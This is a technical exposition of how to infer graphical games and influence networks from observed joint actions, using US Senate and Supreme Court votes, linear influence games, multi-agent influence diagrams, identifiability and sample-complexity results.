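# Learning strategic game structure and agents from observed behaviour

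## Games, graphs and the problem of learning them from behaviour

Game theorists usually start from a description of who the players are, what each of them can do and what each of them wants, and work out how they will act. Learning a game from behaviour is the inverse problem of inferring that description from a record of how the players acted.

Votes in the United States Senate are one such record. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) uses 613 votes from the 1995 session, 380 from 2001 and 215 from 2008, all taken from the Senate's public website. The data form a table with a row for each vote, a column for each of the hundred senators, and a yes or no in every cell (abstentions count as no). The table doesn't record what the senators wanted, whom they listened to, or what bargaining took place beforehand.

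It is easy to count how often a senator votes yes and how often two senators agree, but harder to explain the counts. If two senators vote alike nine times in ten, one may be following the other, both may be following a third, or they may want the same things without influencing each other. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change an outcome. Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, ask which few people one would have to win over to make a desired outcome the only stable one. In their small example, fixing the behaviour of players 1, 2 and 3 still leaves two stable outcomes, while fixing players 1 and 6, both at the fringe of the network, leaves only the desired one. Agreement rates alone would not reveal this, because the answer depends on who responds to whom.

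### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A player is a decision-maker that the analyst takes as given. It need not be one person. A company or a government can be a player, and even a senator's vote comes out of talks with staff and may also reflect the views of voters at home. Each player has a set of actions, here yes and no. A joint action consists of one action for every player, so each row of the Senate table is a joint action. A payoff is the number that the analyst models a player as trying to make large, and it can depend on every player's actions.

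*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives a two-player example. A deterrer has threatened to retaliate against any attack, and either means it or is bluffing. An adversary attacks or refrains without knowing which is true. Each cell below lists the deterrer's payoff first and the adversary's second.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary refrains |
|---|---|---|
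| Deterrer means it | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff it can get, given what the others do. Against an adversary who attacks, the deterrer does best to be bluffing, since losing 1 beats losing 1000. Against an adversary who refrains, it does best to mean the threat. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which every player's action is a best response to the rest. In symbols, with uᵢ for player i's payoff, xᵢ for its action and x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, a joint action x is an equilibrium if

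uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action x′ᵢ.

The deterrence game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the deterrer means its threat and the adversary refrains, and in the other, the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary attacks. Other games have one such equilibrium, many, or none. John Nash proved in 1951 that at least one equilibrium always exists if players may also randomise over their actions.

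In the inverse problem, an analyst who assumes that an observed joint action is an equilibrium learns an inequality about each player's payoffs. The player's action was at least as good for it as any alternative, given what the others were doing. Honorio and Ortiz defend this assumption for the Senate by arguing that senators, by the time they vote, almost always know how the colleagues they care about will vote. That seems reasonable for a roll call, but it would be less reasonable for a sealed-bid auction, where bidders can't see each other's bids.

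### Two ways to draw a game

Writing out a large game in full is impractical. With a hundred players and two actions each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each player needs a payoff for every one of them. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) proposed a shorter description in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, which first appeared in 2001. In a graphical game, each player is a node in a graph, and a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. A player with five neighbours then needs a table of 2⁶, or 64, payoffs. Any game fits this form, since every player can be joined to every other, but the description is much shorter only when the graph is sparse.

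Kearns and colleagues used undirected edges, whereas Honorio and Ortiz use directed ones, so that one senator's payoff can depend on another's vote without the reverse being true. Game theorists usually draw the graph to make the description of a game succinct, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts it, and then ask whether the game is easier to solve. Someone learning from behaviour instead treats the graph as one of the unknowns to infer.

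Suppose three landowners, North, Middle and South, have plots in that order along a road, and each builds either a shop or a house. (This example is simplified from one in Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*.) Each owner gains one unit for every adjacent plot with the same kind of building as their own. The graphical game has three nodes and two edges, North–Middle and Middle–South. North and South share no edge because neither owner's payoff depends on what the other builds.

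North's and South's actions can still be related. The game has exactly two pure-strategy equilibria, one with three shops and one with three houses. An observer who looked at many such roads, all in equilibrium, would find that North and South matched every time. The influence passes through Middle, which is how, as Kearns and colleagues write, a player's action can have a global effect through local ones. An edge in a graphical game therefore represents a dependence in payoffs, not a correlation between actions. Honorio and Ortiz say explicitly that their graph encodes strategic dependence and has no immediate probabilistic meaning.

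The other kind of drawing is the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, which Koller and Milch (2001) introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Its nodes are variables instead of players. Nature sets the value of a chance node, a player chooses the value of a decision node, and a utility node holds a payoff. Each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player, who may have several of each. The arrows form no cycles. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail, and an arrow into a decision node means that the player knows the value of that variable when choosing.

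Blum and colleagues describe how to redraw any graphical game in this form. Under their method, each owner on the road gets one decision node and one utility node. Arrows run into each utility node from the owner's own decision and from the neighbours' decisions. The single edge between North and Middle becomes two arrows, one from North's decision to Middle's utility and one from Middle's decision to North's utility. No arrow enters a decision node, because all three owners choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choices.

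If the road arrives from the north, as in Koller and Milch's version, Middle sees what North has built before choosing. The MAID then gains an arrow from North's decision to Middle's decision. The graphical game stays the same, because the same payoffs still depend on the same actions and it cannot show who saw what. But Middle now picks a policy rather than a single action. A policy is a rule that says what to do (possibly at random) for each thing Middle might observe, such as "build whatever North built".

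Missing arrows are also informative. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university before applying to a firm. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker and loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, so its payoff depends on the worker's temperament. But its hiring system has data only on the worker's education. The MAID therefore has an arrow from temperament to the firm's utility but none to the firm's decision. A graphical game would have no node for temperament, because its nodes represent only players.

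Once every player has settled on a policy, a MAID is a Bayesian network, a graph that splits a joint probability distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on the variables with arrows into it. Hammond and colleagues point out that the arrows among a plain MAID's non-decision variables need only represent the probabilities correctly and may not represent causation. They call a MAID a causal game if its arrows also give the right answer when someone intervenes to change a variable.

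### Observing and intervening

Observational data are collected without an intervention, which is a change that someone imposes on the system from outside. The Senate table is observational, and a simplified version with two senators, A and B, is enough to show what such data can leave undetermined.

Suppose senators A and B each vote yes half the time and agree on 80% of votes. In one model, A tosses a fair coin to decide, and B sees A's vote and matches it with probability 0.8. In another, B tosses the coin and A does the matching. In a third, both watch a party leader who is not in the table, and each matches the leader's vote with probability about 0.89. All three models predict the same frequency for each combination of A's and B's votes. They make different predictions about how one senator would vote if someone fixed the other's vote.

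| Model | Agreement when nobody intervenes | B votes yes if A is made to | A votes yes if B is made to |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A copies B | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Both copy a leader | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data when nobody intervenes. A feature of a model is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it. In this example, the direction of influence is identifiable from votes together with the two experiments, but not from votes alone. A thousand more rows of votes would make the estimate of the 80% more precise but would not help determine who copies whom.

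Observation can settle more than this example suggests. Suppose that X and Z each influence W and have no other connection. Then X and Z are independent, but typically become dependent among cases that share the same value of W. If instead X influences W and W influences Z, then X and Z are typically dependent overall and independent once W is held fixed. We can distinguish these two structures from data if we assume that any independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from a numerical coincidence. We cannot distinguish X → W → Z from the same chain reversed, or from W influencing both X and Z. Vonk and colleagues remark that, in practice, observation alone may reveal only limited parts of a causal graph, and they recommend filling in the rest with expert knowledge where available. For example, knowing that A always votes before B would rule out the model in which A copies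 B's vote.

Payoffs can also be unidentifiable. Changing the −1000s in the deterrence game to −2s leaves the two pure-strategy equilibria unchanged. An analyst who saw only equilibrium play could learn that both players prefer to avoid a war, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Games also complicate the idea of an intervention. Vonk and colleagues extend the deterrence example so that the deterrer is strong or weak with equal probability and sends either an explicit warning or a vague one. In one equilibrium, the deterrer warns explicitly only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the deterrer is weak, whichever warning it receives. Explicit warnings are therefore always followed by peace in the observed data, and the deterrer's average payoff after sending one is 1, even though the warnings themselves do not prevent attacks. If allies force the deterrer to warn explicitly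 whatever its strength, the average drops to 0, because half the time the deterrer is weak, the adversary attacks anyway and the payoff is −1.

That calculation keeps the adversary's policy fixed. An adversary who knew the allies' plan in advance might choose a different policy, which could change the average again. So an experiment on a game has to specify whether the change comes before or after the players choose their policies, and whether they know about it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into the graph with extra nodes, called mechanism variables, that set how each ordinary variable depends on its causes.

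### What there is to find out

Several things are missing from the Senate table. One is the graph, which shows whose votes each senator's payoff depends on. Honorio and Ortiz learn it with linear influence games, in which each player compares a weighted sum of the others' actions with a threshold. They say that votes alone could never validate the direct influences in a learned graph, and that this would take controlled experiments designed with experts on the Senate. The payoffs are also missing, and an analyst may want them even when the graph is known. The depth of the players' reasoning about each other is another unknown, because equilibrium is a strong assumption and real players may think only a step or two ahead. A player in the middle of a game may also need to infer its opponent's type from a set of candidates, each of which is a hypothesis about the opponent's complete policy.

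Methods for all of these take the list of players as given. That is reasonable for senators, but in other systems it may be unclear which variables are decisions or goals in the first place. Kenton and colleagues observe that modellers often just assume the answer. Their example is a machine-learning system built from several components, none of them an agent by itself, and trained in stages with different goals. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also stops the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Watching the rock in its pipe, or the firm in an unchanging market, would not show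 this difference, because it lies in what each would do if conditions changed.

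## Estimating a sparse graphical game from joint actions

Honorio and Ortiz try to recover a game from only a table of votes. They make the problem manageable by restricting the search to linear influence games, which Irfan and Ortiz proposed in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*.

### Linear influence games

Write +1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no. Each player i has a threshold bᵢ and, for every other player j, a weight wᵢⱼ that sets how much j's action matters to i. Player i's payoff is

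uᵢ(x) = xᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other players. Player i does best to vote yes if the weighted sum of the others' votes is above the threshold, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, i is indifferent. A joint action is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no player's payoff is negative.

*Spheres of legislation* (Phillips, Irfan and Ostertag-Hill, 2021) gives an example with four players. Player A has a threshold of 0 and weights of 1 for B, −2 for C and −1.5 for D. If B votes yes while C and D vote no, the weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, so A should vote yes. If B, C and D all vote yes, the sum is −2.5 and A should vote no, so a unanimous yes is not an equilibrium.

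If wᵢⱼ is zero, the graph has no arrow from j to i. In a sparse game, most weights are zero. A game with 100 players has 9,900 weights and 100 thresholds, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ payoffs per player in an unrestricted game. But influences can only add up, so the model would not fit a senator who votes yes only when exactly one of two colleagues does.

### Scoring a game against the votes

A useful score for a candidate game has to rise with the number of observed votes that are equilibria and fall with the game's total number of equilibria. Without the second condition, a game with every weight and threshold set to zero would get the highest possible score. Every player in that game is always indifferent, so all 2ⁿ joint actions of n players are equilibria, and the game fits any table of votes perfectly without explaining it.

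Honorio and Ortiz derive such a score from a simple model of how the data arise. With probability q, an observed joint action is drawn uniformly from the game's N equilibria. Otherwise it is drawn uniformly from the other joint actions. Each equilibrium therefore has probability q/N, and every other joint action has probability (1 − q)/(2ⁿ − N). They require q to be larger than N/2ⁿ, which makes any equilibrium more likely than any non-equilibrium.

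The score is the average log-likelihood, meaning the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each observed joint action. Let π̂ be the observed share, the proportion of the data that are equilibria of the game. Let π be the true share, N/2ⁿ, the proportion of all possible joint actions that are equilibria. Then

average log-likelihood = KL(π̂ ‖ π) − KL(π̂ ‖ q) − n log 2.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), measures how far apart the proportions a and b are, and is zero when they are equal. The first term is large when equilibria appear in the data much more often than they would by chance. The second term penalizes a poor choice of q and is zero when q equals the observed share. The last term, −n log 2, is the score of a model in which all joint actions are equally likely.

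In the example of the three landowners who each build a shop or a house, let neighbours have a weight of 1 for each other and all thresholds be 0. Two of the game's 8 joint actions are then equilibria, namely three shops and three houses. Suppose 80% of observed roads show one of these equilibria and the rest are spread evenly over the other six joint actions. With q = 0.8, each equilibrium has probability 0.4 and each other joint action about 0.033. The average log-likelihood is 0.8 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.033, or about −1.41.

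| Game | Equilibria | Observed share | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbours match | 2 of 8 | 80% | −1.41 |
| North and Middle match, South is indifferent | 4 of 8 | 87% | −1.78 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 8 of 8 | 100% | −2.08 |

The second game accounts for more of the data than the first, but it scores worse because it uses twice as many equilibria to do so.

The formula depends only on the set of equilibria, so two games with the same equilibria get the same score, however different their graphs are. Honorio and Ortiz prefer the sparse ones among such games, mainly because people find them easier to study. This convenience is not evidence that the real influences are sparse.

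The noise in this model is crude because a vote in which one senator out of a hundred departs from an equilibrium is no more likely than a vote in which fifty do. Honorio and Ortiz discuss a more natural alternative in which players start from an equilibrium and each switches independently with some small probability. They set it aside because the likelihood becomes much harder to handle and because the obvious way of fitting it would almost surely return a game with a single equilibrium. A quantal response equilibrium also puts the noise into individual choices, but they know of no method that estimates unknown payoffs along with it.

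### One regression per player

If any set of joint actions could be the equilibria, the best-scoring set would be easy to find. One could sort the observed joint actions by frequency, score the most common one, then the two most common, and so on, and keep the set with the highest score. This takes little more time than sorting the data. But the chosen set can never include an unobserved joint action, so the method tends to overfit to accidents of the sample. Linear influence games are less prone to this because their few parameters usually force some unobserved joint actions to be equilibria too.

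Finding the best linear influence game exactly is much harder. Computing the score requires counting the game's equilibria, and Irfan and Ortiz proved that this problem is #P-complete, which means no fast algorithm is known for it. This holds even when the graph is a star, with all the other players connected only to a central one. When all weights are zero there are 2ⁿ equilibria, but if every weight becomes a tiny positive number, only two remain. An algorithm that improves a game by small adjustments therefore can't use the count to guide its search. Honorio and Ortiz recommend exhaustive search only for up to four players. Even with four players, there are 23,706 different sets of equilibria that a linear influence game can have.

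The method avoids this problem by not counting equilibria. When the true share π is very small, the first term of the score is close to π̂ log(1/π), differing from it by at most log 2. If π is also known to be below some tiny bound, a game with a higher observed share π̂ has a higher guaranteed score. One can then maximise the observed share alone, provided that the trivial game is ruled out in some other way.

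This requires an argument that linear influence games have few equilibria. Suppose each player's weights and threshold are drawn at random, independently of the other players'. Suppose also that, for any given joint action, each player's action is a best response with probability at most κ. In an equilibrium all n players are best responding, so the expected true share of joint actions that are equilibria is at most κⁿ. For many common distributions that are symmetric around zero, such as the normal distribution, κ is 1/2. If all the weights and thresholds are +1 or −1 with equal probability, ties are possible and κ can be as high as 3/4. Even with κ at 3/4, the expected share for 100 players is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

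When κ is exactly 1/2, the expected number of equilibria is 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1. This agrees with simulations by Irfan and Ortiz, who generated random games with 10 to 30 players and almost always found one or two equilibria, and sometimes none. A game fitted to votes is not a random draw, and senators' weights are unlikely to be independent of one another. The games that Honorio and Ortiz fitted to Senate votes support the approximation better than the theorem does, because they mostly had between 100,000 and a million equilibria, which is less than one in 10²⁴ of the possible joint actions.

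The method still has to rule out the trivial game, in which all weights are zero. An observed vote fails to be an equilibrium if at least one player's payoff is negative, so maximising the share of observed votes that are equilibria means minimising the number that fail. Honorio and Ortiz replace this count with a smooth penalty on each player's payoff z, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This loss keeps falling as z rises above zero, so it is lower when players strictly prefer their observed actions than when they are indifferent. For a road with three shops, the three landowners' losses add up to 2.08 if all weights are zero, but only to 0.75 if neighbours have a weight of 1. The loss is also convex, so a standard algorithm can find the minimum without getting stuck at a local one.

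Adding up the players' losses splits the problem into a separate logistic regression for each player. Each regression predicts one senator's vote from the votes of the other 99, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the arrows into that senator. Honorio and Ortiz also try a support vector machine, which penalises only payoffs below 1. Both methods run in time polynomial in the number of players.

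They also propose a simultaneous version that fits all players together. Its loss for one observed vote is log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−zᵢ)), which is always smaller than the sum of the separate losses. It is also closer to the all-or-nothing count, because a vote stops being an equilibrium as soon as one player would rather switch, however many others would also switch. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) later gives conditions under which the separate regressions recover the right equilibria. The most important condition is that every player's payoff is strictly positive in every true equilibrium.

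### Tests on simulated games

To compare the learned games with a known one, Honorio and Ortiz first simulated data from a game they built with four players and four equilibria. They generated 50 joint actions for training, 50 for choosing the sparsity penalty and 50 for testing, and repeated this 50 times for each of three values of q (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). When q was 0.9, all the methods recovered the equilibria perfectly. The regressions and support vector machines came closer to the true distribution than exhaustive search, which finds the highest likelihood on the training data but overfitted with only 50 samples.

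A second game had nine players, 16 equilibria and a mixture of positive and negative weights. The regressions and support vector machines again did better than the alternatives, and simultaneous logistic regression did best. A third test used random 20-player games and 10 to 300 samples. The advantage was largest when the true game had fewer than about 20 equilibria and disappeared in dense games with only negative weights, which had more than 1,000 equilibria.

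The method had trouble with simple games in which the graph was fairly dense and all the weights were positive. These games usually had just two equilibria, everyone playing +1 and everyone playing −1. A method that kept the count of equilibria in its objective did better on them, but it is practical only for up to about 15 players. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that leaving out the count worsens the results on these games. This matters for studying legislatures, where a strong pull towards consensus is a natural thing to look for.

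The alternative in most of these tests was an Ising model, which gives each joint action a probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ cᵢxᵢ), where the first sum runs over pairs of players and cᵢ is player i's own leaning towards +1. The model has no payoffs or best responses, so a positive weight between two senators means only that they tend to agree, given how everyone else votes.

To see when each model works better, Honorio and Ortiz mixed data from a four-player game with data from a four-variable Ising model in five proportions. The Ising model did much better when all the data came from an Ising model, and the game did better as more of the data came from a game. The Ising model's performance also declined more gradually when the data did not suit it. Since the results depend on the source of the data, one cannot assume in advance which model will predict real votes better.

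### Votes in Congress

Honorio and Ortiz compared the methods on real votes from the 1995, 2001 and 2008 Senate sessions. They kept only 20 of the 100 senators, chosen at random within groups, because reporting a likelihood still requires counting equilibria. They split the votes into three parts and used each in turn for training, validation and testing. In all three sessions, the regressions and support vector machines gave the held-out votes a higher likelihood than the Ising model did, and simultaneous logistic regression again gave the highest.

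Honorio and Ortiz take this as further evidence that the weights can be read as parts of a game. It is evidence that the Senate's votes cluster on a small set of joint actions, and that a linear influence game describes this set well. But the votes could also cluster without any senator responding to another, for example if party leaders told everyone how to vote. Predicting the votes better than the Ising model does cannot rule this out.

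A popular way of fitting an Ising model uses the same separate logistic regressions as fitting a game. An Ising model needs symmetric weights, so the analyst has to reconcile the estimates of wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ. A game allows the two weights to differ, which Honorio and Ortiz regard as an advantage because one senator can then influence another without being influenced in return. However, unequal estimates are weak evidence of asymmetric influence, because the regressions give unequal estimates even when the true weights are equal, as they are in an Ising model.

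The earlier example of senators A and B, who each vote yes half the time and agree on 80% of votes, illustrates this limitation. Without a sparsity penalty, logistic regression gives A a weight of log 4, about 1.39, for B's vote, and B the same weight for A's. The fitted game therefore has an arrow in each direction, and it would have the same two arrows whether B copied A, A copied B, or both copied a leader who is missing from the table.

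Honorio and Ortiz therefore warn against treating a learned graph as the true one. They say this warning would hold even if the Senate really were a linear influence game, which they consider very unlikely. They use "influence" only for influences that the model defines, and they aim to get the equilibria right.

Honorio and Ortiz fitted games to the votes of all 100 senators in each Congress from the 101st to the 111th (1989 to 2010), with an average of 337 votes per session. The weights between senators of the same party were larger than those between parties, and the cross-party weights shrank over the period. Simultaneous logistic regression gave sparser graphs than the separate regressions and showed the division between the parties more clearly. These patterns describe whole blocs of senators and agree with what is known about the period, but growing ideological distance between the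 parties would produce them as easily as a change in who influences whom.

Findings about individual senators are less secure. In a graph for the 110th Congress (2007 to early 2009), Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Joe Biden all have very few outgoing arrows. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that these senators were busy running for president and exercised their influence through others. Another possible explanation is that candidates miss votes while campaigning and the data count each missed vote as a no, which would make their recorded votes poor predictors of anyone else's. A separate analysis of the 2008 session ranks senators by the total size of their outgoing weights, and Clinton is among the top five. The two analyses use different measures and cover different votes, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they lead to different conclusions about whether Clinton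 was influential.

### Adding the content of the bills

The plain model has no information about what a bill proposes. If two conservative senators tend to support the same bills, the regressions can account for this agreement only through weights and thresholds, so the estimated graph may include an arrow between them even though neither cares how the other votes.

Irfan and Gordon (2019), in *The Power of Context in Networks*, address this by combining the game with a standard model from political science. Each senator has an ideal point pᵢ on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive), and each bill has a polarity a on the same line. The senator's payoff becomes

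uᵢ(x) = xᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + pᵢa − tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the threshold. A conservative bill now pushes conservative senators towards yes and liberal ones towards no, whatever their colleagues do. The polarity of a new bill is unknown before the vote, so Irfan and Gordon borrow it from the known bill with the most similar subject codes.

The difference was large for the Keystone XL oil pipeline bill, which the Senate passed by 62 votes to 36. The plain linear influence game had 287,400 equilibria, and the median one matched 50 senators' votes, about as many as random guessing would. The extended model had a single equilibrium, which matched 91. Irfan and Gordon report similar results for liberal and centrist bills. They trained the model on the first session of the 114th Senate (2015 to 2017) and used the second to choose its penalties, so neither session gives a fully independent test. Even so, the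 comparison suggests that the plain game mostly describes which coalitions are possible and does little to predict which one will form for a particular bill.

Phillips and his co-authors let the graph change with the subject of the bill. They sorted 722 bills from 2015 to 2019 into four overlapping groups (security, economics, energy and infrastructure, and public welfare) and learned a separate linear influence game for each. They found that polarisation varied a good deal between groups. Their treatment of missing data calls for some caution, because they filled in an absent senator's vote with the average vote of the senator's party, which builds some party loyalty into the data before fitting.

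A different extension treats abstention as a separate action. In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from interacting with each other player, and there can be more than two actions. (With only two actions, these games have the same possible sets of equilibria as linear influence games.) *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017) fits such a game to 63 bills from 2016, with yes, abstain and no as the actions. The resulting graph has separate Republican and Democratic parts and also groups some senators by region. Finding the party division with a different model and a different coding of abstentions makes it more credible that the division comes from the votes rather than the method.

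### The most influential senators

Irfan and Ortiz use the learned games to search for the most influential players, meaning the smallest group whose actions are compatible only with a desired equilibrium, such as a unanimous yes. Finding this group is hard in general, so they use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the player whose action rules out the most remaining equilibria, until only the desired one is left. If there are h equilibria, the group it finds is at most 1 + log h times as large as the smallest possible one.

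They tried this on the nine Supreme Court justices who served together from 1994 to 2004. The data cover 971 votes, and a yes means, roughly, that a justice sided with the majority. In the learned game, 589 of these votes are equilibria. Two patterns account for 523 of them, a unanimous court (438 times) and one split of five conservative and moderate justices against four liberals (85 times). In the game, either Antonin Scalia or Clarence Thomas, together with one of the four liberals, is enough to ensure unanimity. This makes sense as a prediction, because a case that puts Scalia and a liberal justice on the same side is probably not one that divides the court.

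The Senate games are larger. The game for the 101st Congress (1989 to 1991) has 936 arrows and 143,601 equilibria, and the one for the 110th has 762 arrows and 310,608 equilibria. Finding all the equilibria for the 110th took about seven hours on a desktop computer. Five senators, none of them among the most connected, were enough to single out a unanimous yes in the 101st Congress. It took six senators in the 110th and ten in the 112th (2011 to 2013).

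Irfan and Ortiz point out that the increase from six to ten fits the common view that Congress had become more polarised. But the size of the group depends heavily on the model. For the 114th Senate, Irfan and Gordon found that the plain game needed nine senators, while their model with bill content needed only four. The increase could therefore reflect a change in the bills as much as a change in the senators.

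The word "influential" can also mislead. Suppose A is indifferent, B copies A, and C copies B. The only equilibria are a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. C's yes is compatible only with the first, so C alone counts as a most influential group, even though neither A nor B responds to C's vote. If someone bribed C to vote yes, A and B could both go on voting no. The definition requires the selected players to be best responding too, so it covers the case where C votes yes willingly but not the case where someone makes C do so.

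Irfan and Ortiz's results on the filibuster, in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate, show how much this can matter. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. In the game for the 110th Congress, they found groups of three senators for which every equilibrium with all three voting yes has at least 60 yes votes and the support of most Democrats. They then fixed a few senators at yes, started everyone else at no, and let the others respond until none of them wanted to change. No group of three or fewer produced 60 yes votes this way. Among groups of four, 1,189 did, but in 536 of these at least one of the four would have preferred to vote no. This second calculation depends on how the other senators start, and it assumes that the learned weights are correct, which the votes alone do not justify.

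## Which graphs joint actions can tell apart, and how much data it takes

A learned game can have the same equilibria as the true game but a different graph. Honorio and Ortiz illustrate this with three linear influence games that share the same equilibria. Each has three players, positive weights and thresholds of zero. In the chain, player 2 copies player 1 and player 3 copies player 2. In the star, players 2 and 3 both copy player 1. In the complete graph, each player matches the other two when they agree and is indifferent when they disagree.

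All three games have the same two pure-strategy equilibria, everyone playing +1 and everyone playing −1. In the chain and the star, nobody influences player 1, so it is indifferent between its actions, and the others match it in equilibrium. In the complete graph, a player who plays differently from the other two gains by switching. Honorio and Ortiz call games equivalent if they have the same set of pure-strategy equilibria.

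Equivalent games get the same score on any table of observations, so adding observations does not help distinguish them. A preference for sparse graphs counts against the complete graph, which has six arrows, but it cannot separate the chain from the star, because each has two.

An experiment can tell all three graphs apart by making player 1 play +1 and player 2 play −1. Player 3 then plays −1 in the chain, where it follows player 2, and +1 in the star, where it follows player 1. In the complete graph, the two influences cancel, so player 3 is indifferent.

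One trial may not be enough, since an indifferent player could choose either action. Repeating the trial helps if player 3 breaks ties at random. If player 3 always breaks ties towards +1, repetition can't distinguish it from a player in the star, but swapping the two imposed actions can. After the swap, player 3 would switch to −1 in the star but stay at +1 if it were indifferent.

Fixing one player at a time also works, but the choice of player matters. The table lists the outcomes in which the other two players are both best responding. Each outcome gives the actions of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

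| Game | Player 1 made to play + | Player 2 made to play + | Player 3 made to play + |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +++ | +++ or −++ | +++ or −−+ |
| Star | +++ | +++ or −+− | +++ or −−+ |
| Complete graph | +++ or +−− | +++ or −+− | +++ or −−+ |

Fixing player 3 does not help identify the game. If the players sometimes settle on each outcome open to them, fixing player 1 can reveal the complete graph and fixing player 2 can reveal the chain.

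Honorio and Ortiz mention that equilibria in which players randomise would also distinguish the games. For example, player 1 tossing a coin while player 2 plays +1 and player 3 plays −1 is an equilibrium only in the star. But a table of votes records only actions, not the probabilities behind them, so an analyst would need many rounds of the same randomised equilibrium to recognise it.

### How many observations recover the equilibria

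Since votes alone can't determine the graph, Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, try to recover the set of equilibria instead. They consider linear influence games with n players and at most k influences on each player. They prove that on the order of k² log n joint actions are enough for the separate logistic regressions to recover the equilibrium set with high probability, and that every method needs at least on the order of k log n joint actions.

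The formulas omit a constant factor, but they show how the amount of data required grows. Going from 100 players to 10,000 only doubles log n, while doubling the number of influences on each player quadruples k². The data requirement therefore grows much more slowly with the number of players than with the density of the graph.

The lower bound comes from a family of games that are hard to tell apart. In each game, k players always prefer −1 and everyone else wants to do the opposite of those k. Each game has a single equilibrium, so finding it means identifying the k players. With 100 players and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets. If equilibrium play is rare, each observation gives too little information to narrow these down quickly. With fewer than ten observations, any method will then fail at least half the time on some game in the family, though ten may not be enough either.

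The theorem covers any noise model in which every joint action can occur and each equilibrium is more likely than any non-equilibrium. Honorio and Ortiz's original model treats all non-equilibria alike, and Ghoshal and Honorio call it global noise. Under local noise, each player departs from an equilibrium independently, with a probability below one half.

Neither kind of noise helps identify the graph. Local departures are mistakes that no other player reacts to, so their pattern is the same in the chain, the star and the complete graph. If player 3 saw player 2's mistake and copied it, the mistake would work like a small experiment on whether player 2 influences player 3.

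The k² log n figure also depends on the noise. Under global noise, it holds only if q, the share of equilibrium play, is so small that equilibria appear not much more often than chance. If q is a constant such as 0.8, the guarantee weakens to k⁴ log n. Less noise calls for more data here because nearly noiseless data consist of a few joint actions repeated many times. Each player's action then predicts everyone else's, so the regressions have little basis for dividing weight among the other players.

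Ghoshal and Honorio tested the k² log n growth on random games with 10 to 20 players and one, three or five influences on each. As the sample grew, recovery went from very unlikely to very likely, and the sample size at which this happened scaled as predicted. In the tests with global noise, at most 1% of observations were equilibria, and the constant can be large in such conditions. The baseline sample size in these tests, which they scaled up and down, was about 111,000 joint actions for 20 players with three influences each. A Senate session has only a few hundred votes, although equilibria are probably far more common among them.

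### Why edges are harder to recover than equilibria

The theorem requires every player's payoff to be strictly positive in every equilibrium. The regressions always get the weights slightly wrong, so if a player is indifferent in some equilibrium, even a tiny error can make its payoff negative and remove that equilibrium from the learned game. Because every action is +1 or −1, a total error of ε in a player's weights and threshold changes its payoff by at most ε. Any equilibrium in which all payoffs exceed ε is therefore still an equilibrium of the learned game.

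By this argument, the learned game keeps the true equilibria, but it may also have extra ones. If a joint action fails to be an equilibrium only because one player's payoff is −0.001, a small error could make that payoff positive and create a false equilibrium. Ruling this out requires a margin on the non-equilibria too, which the theorem does not assume. The simulated games had such a margin. Their nonzero weights were all −1, their thresholds were 0 and each player had an odd number of influences, so every payoff was an odd whole number, at least 1 away from zero.

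Recovering the edges would also require mutual incoherence, which roughly means that the actions of players who do not influence player i must not be too predictable from the actions of those who do. Pradeep Ravikumar and colleagues needed this condition when they used the same regressions to find the edges of an Ising model. It is doubtful for a legislature in which parties vote as blocs, because the senators who influence a colleague vote like many who do not. Ghoshal and Honorio do not need the condition, because if two senators always vote alike, giving the weight to either one leaves the equilibria in the data unchanged.

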